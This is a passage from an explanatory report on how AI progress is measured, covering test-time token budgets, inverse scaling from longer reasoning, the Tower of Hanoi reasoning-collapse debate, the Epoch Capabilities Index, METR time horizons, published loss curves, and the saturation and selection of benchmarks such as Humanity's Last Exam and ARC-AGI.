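Greater reach is a likely reason for the later plateaus. A model's curve stops rising once the model has solved every problem it can, and hard problems tend to take more tokens. A model that can solve only the easier problems therefore plateaus early, while one with greater reach may still be solving hard ones after several million tokens. Greater efficiency has the opposite effect, because a model that needs fewer tokens for the same problems plateaus sooner. The FrontierMath results fit this explanation, since reach grew most there and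 efficiency did not clearly change. A test with a small token budget can therefore understate progress, because it cuts newer models off before they solve the problems that older models could not solve at all.

### One long run or several short ones

Repeated submission raised scores on all five main benchmarks, with gains ranging from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where models gained 25 points after their first submission if they were told whether each answer was right, and 9 if they were not. Nobody can give that feedback on a question whose answer is unknown, so the 9-point gain is the better guide to such questions. Feedback also raised the gain on SWE-Bench Pro from 13 points to 16, but it made no statistically significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

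McFadyen and colleagues then compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, keeping the total budget the same and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. At the full budget, ten runs raised the share of tasks solved from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where a run succeeded if it scored above 0.38. On the three benchmarks that involve running code, the gain was only 3 to 6 points, and ten runs overtook one only when the total budget was in the millions of tokens. These tasks take a lot of work to solve, so short runs often end too early.

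Splitting the budget helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long run. A user also has to pick the right answer from the ten, the same difficulty that Brown and colleagues found on MATH.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning within a single answer does not help indefinitely. *s1* (2025) reports that the methods it tested for extending a model's reasoning either stopped improving results or failed for other reasons, such as reaching the limit on how much text the model could handle.

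*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* shows that more reasoning can even lower accuracy, using tasks designed to produce this effect. One type of question states that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it was asked to reason for longer. Accuracy fell to about 80% when the irrelevant material was computer code instead. The models seemed to use everything they could from the question, and longer reasoning gave them more chances to do so.

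The largest drop occurred when the researchers let DeepSeek-R1 choose how long to reason. They ranked its five answers to each question by length, and on questions with five distracting statements, accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. Longer reasoning may not have caused the errors, because a model that has already made a mistake may write more. The researchers did not see this drop in DeepSeek-R1 when they set the reasoning budget themselves.

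The effect also depends on the model and the task. OpenAI's o3 remained fairly stable on the fruit questions when the researchers controlled its reasoning budget, and it improved with longer reasoning on the versions containing code. When asked to predict grades, some models relied on plausible but misleading information as they reasoned for longer, and including a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. Developers therefore have little reason to expect longer reasoning to hurt performance on ordinary mathematics, but more reason to expect harm on simple questions surrounded by irrelevant material.

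### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle is large enough. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

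The researchers compared reasoning models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answered directly. On small puzzles, the direct versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better, and on large ones, both scored almost zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although most were far below their token limits. Giving them the solution procedure did not help.

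Lawsen (2025) blamed the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. The reply objected that some solutions were too long to write out. It also objected to the scoring of River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the Apple researchers had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

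The objection about River Crossing was correct. Shojaee and colleagues removed the cases with six or more pairs from a revised version, but noted that models already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat that held three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

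The objection about output length explains much less. Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000.

| Disks | Minimum moves | Tokens to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |

Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, far below the limit. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models cut their answers short. But Shojaee and colleagues found that on eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, so the models were also making mistakes. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini still failed at about eight disks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a model make one move at a time and see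 the result, but this did not delay the collapse either.

An accumulation of small errors can explain much of the collapse. A model whose first mistake comes after 40 moves on average gets about 97.5% of its moves right. By the formula for multi-step tasks, it would complete all 255 moves only 0.2% of the time. But the same reliability would give a success rate of just 46% on five disks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect, so its reliability per move must have fallen as the puzzle grew. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separated the two effects by keeping the number of disks at ten and asking for progressively more of the moves. Accuracy collapsed in the same way, and the results fitted a build-up of small random errors.

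The Tower of Hanoi also makes progress look slow, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that halves its error rate per move can therefore handle only about one more disk. Newer models do get further on such puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro reached level 5 or 6 on most of them before its results worsened, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually failed between levels 1 and 3 on the puzzles with many constraints or steps.

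The ability to run code makes a much larger difference. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) describes a different task that requires long sequences of dependent steps. At the greatest depth, one frontier model without tools solved 1 out of 100 problems and another solved none. When one of them could write and run code, it solved 44 out of 50. If a program can carry out the steps, a model's error rate per step matters much less than its ability to write that program.

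## Comparisons across released models

A training sweep changes one thing at a time, but only in models far smaller than the ones people use. Comparing released models covers much larger ones, but these differ in size, training text, method and date all at once. A 2026 model may have had more compute than a 2023 model, but it probably also had better data and more reinforcement learning, and any of these could explain a higher score. Charts of released models therefore show the pace of AI improvement more clearly than its causes.

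### Common factors in benchmark scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed a partial solution in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of about 100 public models. This method looks for a few factors that account for most of the differences in scores. If models that do well on science questions also do well on general knowledge and common sense, a single factor can represent all three. The first factor accounted for about 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second mainly reflected mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming.

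Their forecasts take two steps. Within a family of models trained in the same way, each factor S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S = θ × log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. An S-shaped curve, the same for all families, then converts the factors into a score on a particular task. Forecasters can fit this second curve to existing models from many developers without training any themselves. Ruan and colleagues fitted it to weaker models and predicted how well stronger ones, including GPT-4, would do on several emergent tasks and on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

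Only the first step measures how much compute improves scores, and it works because the models in a family share a method. The second step relates scores to other scores. A study from February 2026 found that the first factor rises with compute while the second and third stay almost flat. This suggests that more compute makes a model better at most things together but hardly changes its relative strengths, which would then depend mainly on its data and training method.

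### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index also reduces many scores to one number, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its standard form, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The fitting program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, models don't all have to take the same tests, so a model from 2022 and one from 2026 can be on the same scale even if they share no benchmark. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

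The table applies the formula to two invented tests, with a = 0.1 and difficulties of 120 and 160.

| Model's index score | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 95% | 27% |
| 160 | 98% | 50% |
| 170 | 99% | 73% |

The index can keep rising after models saturate a test, if harder tests are available. But the size of a point depends on the formula, so a rise from 160 to 170 is not necessarily the same amount of progress as one from 140 to 150.

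In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), against 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. A few days later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Scores can change when Epoch AI revises its estimates. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had earlier put GPT-6 Astra at 166. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new method meant to estimate uncertainty better.

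Lee also calculated separate indices for different fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower overall score but scored 167 in software engineering. The overall index does not show such differences, and the February study suggests they have little to do with compute.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more thoroughly by fitting eight kinds of curve to part of the record and checking how well each predicted the next six months. Progress had accelerated on three of four measures: the index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the trend best. Reasoning models started higher and improved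 two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused reinforcement learning on such conditions, but also notes that it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. They may therefore reflect the same change in training, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than agreement among three independent measures would be.

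### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. It gives a model many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where t is the human time, H is the 50% time horizon and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With an H of 4 hours and a β of 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is then only one hour. A horizon of four hours does not mean that the model can work alone for four hours, or that it completes every shorter task.

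METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every 7 months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the estimate for newer models fell to about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. A later METR update, from November 2026, gave a similar doubling time of about 3.6 months, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news article.

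The time horizons of individual models have become harder to measure. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. But Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the second estimate. Compared with Opus 4.5's estimate, the horizon could have risen by a tenth or become almost fourteen times as long. Cotra explains that the interval is wide because the model had nearly saturated the test, which had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those tasks take people instead of measuring it.

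The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks requiring judgment than on coding. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

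### Horizons in other fields

METR's best-known time horizons are for software tasks. In July 2025, METR published *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which compares them with time horizons in other fields. It uses existing benchmarks for which METR could find or estimate how long the tasks take humans.

| Field | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition programming, mathematics contests and science questions | roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more | doubled every 2 to 6 months |
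| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | not directly comparable | about 0.6 doublings a year |

If the time horizon for screen-based work doubles every four months, as it does for software, then a gap of 40 to 100 times keeps it about two years behind. The driving horizon, however, falls further behind software each year, because at 0.6 doublings a year it grows only about 1.5 times while the software horizon grows eight times.

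These differences do not measure returns to compute, because the comparison follows models over time and developers did not put equal effort into every field. METR thought that poor tools might explain part of the short horizon for computer use. A driving system must also run on the computer in the car, which limits the size of the model. The human times are rough estimates. An expert with years of study may need only a few minutes to answer a science question, and it is debatable whether a model that answers it has done a few minutes' work.

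### Benchmark horizons and everyday work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on the tasks their own staff give to AI. Naam compared the 80% time horizons in this data with those that forecasters estimate from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters' estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, the ratios were over 100.

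Part of the gap may come from the conversion. If the index rises by 14 points a year (Epoch AI's recent estimate) and horizons double every 3.6 months, each doubling corresponds to about 4 points. An error of 5 points in the index would then change the estimated horizon by a factor of 2.3. Explaining the full factor of 33 would take an error of about 21 points, which is implausibly large. The relationship between index and horizon might also not hold for the strongest models, and few tasks are long enough to test it.

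The rest of the gap probably reflects a real difference between benchmark tasks and ordinary work. A benchmark task usually comes with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while a job inside a company often depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from Epoch AI, where six models attempted real tasks from the organisation's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

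A constant gap would be compatible with rapid progress, since a factor of 33 is a delay of about 18 months if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Naam's more serious finding is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This evidence covers only four months at one company, and staff may also give AI harder work as the models improve. Still, a benchmark time horizon is a poor guide to the length of the jobs a company can hand over to AI.

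### Loss at OpenAI

Loss avoids some of these difficulties because it does not depend on a choice of tasks. Developers had usually kept their models' losses secret, but on 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on a held-out sample of the company's own code. KIberblick lists the values and the abilities that Pachocki associated with them. The third column converts each loss into the probability the model typically gave the right next token, calculated as a geometric mean.

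| Model | Loss | Probability of right token | Associated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | useful written reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 47% | new results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | unknown, but Pachocki expects major advances |

Small changes in loss therefore came with large changes in ability. But Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses afterwards. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which loss. The table also provides no way to predict which ability will appear next.

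METR's Cotra and Denain got the yearly falls in loss mentioned earlier, 0.022 before February 2026 and 0.156 afterwards, by fitting two straight lines to 13 models, leaving out the newest, an unreleased internal model. Loss fell unevenly in the first period, by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then by only about 0.01 over the next two years, up to o3. If the rate since February 2026 continued, OpenAI's released models would reach 0.70 about five months after GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a loss of 0.761. That rate is uncertain because there are few models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that METR estimated the acceleration at 4 to 10 times.

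Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was a measurement artefact. The test text is all code, and newer models train on more code, so their loss could fall faster on code than on other text. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that this explains the whole shape but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledged that its test sample was small.

A change in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the curve. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens and a total loss of 910, or 0.91 per token. If a new tokenizer splits the passage into 950 tokens and the model predicts it equally well, the loss per token rises to 0.958. Such a change would have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and made the later acceleration look larger than it was.

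### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. The values cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's, because each company uses its own test text, but the slopes offer a partial check on the acceleration. According to 凤凰网's article, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 (March 2023) to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 0.243 for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026). The loss therefore fell by about 0.018 a year in the first period and 0.023 a year in the second. Including an unreleased model from November 2026, with a loss of 0.225, raises the second figure to about 0.031. Anthropic's progress sped up, but by less than a factor of two over these periods. OpenAI may have improved faster after a slow stretch, or its chart may exaggerate the change.

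Kaplan objected to using loss as a limit on AI development mainly because loss misses the effects of reinforcement learning. The table shows the evidence that 凤凰网 reports. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Loss, on its developer's text | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
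| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly equal losses, but their scores rise by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The version of Epoch AI's public index that covers models up to December 2025 shows the same pattern, with a rise of about 18 points from GPT-4o to o3. The result therefore does not depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. Much of the gain must have come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, both of which take compute.

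In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve when their loss stays the same. The data covered 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026 with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each model's loss after pretraining in a way that does not depend on the tokenizer, then fitted a formula to predict the index score from that loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%).

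The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages or other text instead of code. This weakens Ord's objection to using code, but doesn't show that OpenAI's sample was reliable. The 52% excludes the jump from GPT-4o to o1, because all 19 models were reasoning models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, especially if a limit on loss led developers to put more effort into other methods.

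### The return to compute within a model family

None of these charts has training compute on its horizontal axis, and OpenAI has not published the numbers needed to redraw its own chart that way. For some open models, the developers have disclosed the model's size and the amount of training text, which are enough to estimate training compute. The table combines these figures for three generations of Meta's Llama models with the index scores in Epoch AI's data up to December 2025.

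| Family | Smallest and largest model | Increase in compute | Index scores | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | 7 and 65 billion parameters | 13 times | 91 and 109 | 16 points |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 7 and 70 billion | 10 times | 94 and 114 | 19 points |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | 8 and 405 billion | 51 times | 115 and 128 | 7 points |

These are rough estimates of the return to compute with method and date held nearly constant. The uncertainty is large, since the interval for the smallest LLaMA model spans 35 points. The smaller return for Llama 3.1 could come from that uncertainty, from the scale of the index or from the models themselves. All three families predate the widespread use of reinforcement learning for reasoning.

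Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had been growing four to five times a year. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 7 to 19 points to the index score, that growth would add about 4 to 13 points a year. The best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so larger training runs could explain anywhere from less than a third of the progress to nearly all of it.

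### Better methods at equal compute

The other way to separate the two causes is to compare models released at different times that used about the same compute. Epoch AI does this statistically, using index scores and estimates of training compute to find how much less compute newer models need to reach a given score. The answer can vary considerably between individual models.

| Model | Date | Approximate training FLOP | Index score |
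|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 104 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 111 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 114 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | July 2024 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 115 |
| phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion parameters | April 2024 | 0.75 × 10^23 | 117 |

Scores rose 11 points across the first four models, over about two and a half years and at similar compute, mostly because Chinchilla balanced model size and training text better. Microsoft's phi-3-mini scored slightly higher than the fourth model with about a tenth of the compute. It was trained on heavily filtered web pages and on text written by other models. Its compute total excludes what those models used. Carefully chosen text may also raise benchmark scores more than general ability.

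In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to measure how better methods affected loss. Better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given loss about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year. Growth in compute still contributed more to the total improvement than better methods did.

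Splitting progress between compute and better methods assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier estimates implied that training had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but in small models the known improvements together gave less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the difference came from the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grew with compute. Accounting for this raised the total to almost 7,000-fold. Some of the progress that people credit to better methods would have been much smaller without the growth in compute.

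Recent disclosures from Anthropic suggest that methods now matter more than the size of the final training run. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so each of these models used at most about five times as much. At the highest return in the Llama table, a fivefold increase would add 13 points, but Fable 5.2 scores about 48 points more than the original GPT-4. If Fable 5.2 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, most of that gain must have come from something other than a larger training run.

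Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, but still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers use it for experiments, producing training text and reinforcement learning. As with Olmo 3, the compute used for experiments is not included in the finished model's FLOP count. A company with little compute therefore could not expect the same progress from methods alone.

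AI models may also be speeding up the search for better methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the acceleration came from AI assistance rather than additional compute.

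## Which benchmarks saturated and which tasks stay hard

Single benchmarks saturate quickly, so an index that combines many of them can keep rising only while someone keeps adding harder tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured how common saturation is in 60 text benchmarks, most of them taken from the evaluation reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025.

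### Nearly half of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and are near the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are that close together but not near that maximum, they call the benchmark stagnant. In that case, the models may share a weakness that a new training method could remove.

Their saturation index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, with the standard error of that gap:

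R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error

index = e^(−R²)

The index runs from 0 to 1, and 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and the two scores are 90% and 88%. The usual standard error of the gap is about 0.44 percentage points, so the gap is 4.5 standard errors and the index is almost zero. But Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, so that a few huge tests don't dominate the results. The test then counts as having 100 questions, which raises the standard error to 4.4 points and the index to 0.82, so the test counts as highly saturated.

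By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. Using the full number of questions instead of its square root barely changes the ranking, which correlates at 0.92 with the original, but only 18% of benchmarks stay in the same one of five saturation bands. The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so five models bunched at 30% can look as saturated as five bunched at 95%. The count of 29 is therefore rough, and it may include some tests on which progress has stalled at low scores.

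A benchmark's age and its number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although the age trend was not statistically significant on its own. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the saturation formula, because more questions shrink the standard error.

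Several common safeguards made no clear difference:

- Keeping the questions secret did not help, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, which is too few to settle the matter.
- Tests with open-ended answers saturated about as often as multiple-choice tests.
- Multilingual tests seemed to last longer, but they were 16 months younger on average.

Benchmarks with questions written by experts seemed to stay hard for longer, as they were less saturated than other benchmarks of a similar age. One of the study's examples was ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning puzzles, but the leading models have since come close to the maximum score.

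### Errors in the answer key

Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks, including leaked questions, ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys. Wrong answer keys lower the highest possible score and hide differences between strong models.

In an invented example, a test has 1,000 questions, and its answer key is wrong on 50 of them. Models A and B answer those 50 correctly, but the key marks them wrong. On the other 950, A makes 40 mistakes and B makes 10. The models score 91% and 94%, so B seems to make a third fewer errors than A, but 50 of B's 60 marked errors come from the faulty key. With a corrected key, the models score 96% and 99%, and B makes three quarters fewer errors than A.

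In the word-sense test described in the first section, for example, GPT-5.5 had been right and the answer key wrong on nine tenths of the items that experts relabelled. The old scores overcounted its errors by 185, and readers might have mistaken these for the part of the task that models cannot learn.

Programming benchmarks can fail in the same way. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming faults, many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working code. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the software projects in training. Because faulty tests lower scores and prior exposure raises them, a plateau on such a benchmark is weak evidence about programming ability.

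### Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI

When Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced Humanity's Last Exam in a paper of the same name, the best model scored 8% on its expert questions, and the exam looked likely to stay hard. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The rise does not come only from better models, because Fable 5.2 could use tools and larger token budgets alone can add about 12 points. How much higher scores can go depends partly on how accurate the answer key is. The exam's makers have issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, called HLE-Diamond. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models.

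ARC-AGI changed even faster. The first two tests in the series consist of abstract visual puzzles. The third dates from March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of these games. R&D World reports that every frontier model tested at the launch scored below 1%. The table gives later scores from *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, which makes the tests.

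| Model | Date, 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

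Some of the jump in the last column came from the software around the models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two set-ups. In the standard one, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and it scored 17.5% with low reasoning effort and 62.7% with the maximum. In the other, OpenAI's software preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and the model scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort. More reasoning only partly made up for the lost memory, and the best run without that memory cost more ($26,000) than the best run with it ($19,000).

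Earlier models had the same problem. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, five times its leaderboard score, after OpenAI changed two settings. The real improvement between July and September was therefore smaller than the table shows, though still very large.

ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than models, even after models learned to win. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels.

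Smaller models still fail at ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 is only 7.5 points behind the larger Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-1, but 70 points behind on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 thus behaves like an emergent task, and it would still look persistently hard if we only had results from small models.

### How selection shapes these histories

A test that every model passes is useless for comparing them, so benchmark makers look for questions that current models get wrong. Phan and colleagues rejected candidate questions that leading models could already answer. This filtering makes the first scores artificially low, and some of the later rise would happen even if models did not improve.

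Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 500 candidate questions and no chance on another 500. The benchmark's makers let it try each question once and keep only the 700 or so that it fails, so its initial score on the benchmark is zero. On a second try, the same model would get about 120 of the 700 right, or 17%.

Tests are retired once models solve them, so looking only at the tests in use makes models seem to be failing, whatever the year. ARC Prize, for example, designs each generation of its test to go beyond the one before as models improve, so the newest always looks hard. The histories of famous tests give the opposite impression, because they show one steep rise after another. Neither group of tests is a fair sample of the tasks people care about, partly because a benchmark needs answers that are easy to mark, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks with such answers.

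Writing hard questions with checkable answers is also becoming difficult. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the summary of TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. In the paper that introduced the test, GPT-6 Astra had already solved 98% of the problems, at an average cost of under $3 each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model also scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest level.

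### Two open problems in mathematics

Famous open problems avoid part of this selection effect because mathematicians posed them long before AI models existed. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

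The second problem, the Jacobian conjecture, held that a map defined by polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a nonzero constant. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Claude Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that people can verify the counterexample extremely quickly, but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

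Mathematicians could check both results, and no answers existed beforehand that could have leaked into the training text. The results show that models can go beyond what people already know. We can't estimate a success rate from them, though, because developers announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the ones their models fail to solve.

The tasks in the rest of this section were also selected, in this case because models still do badly on them. The useful question is what keeps models from doing better.

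### Judging research proposals

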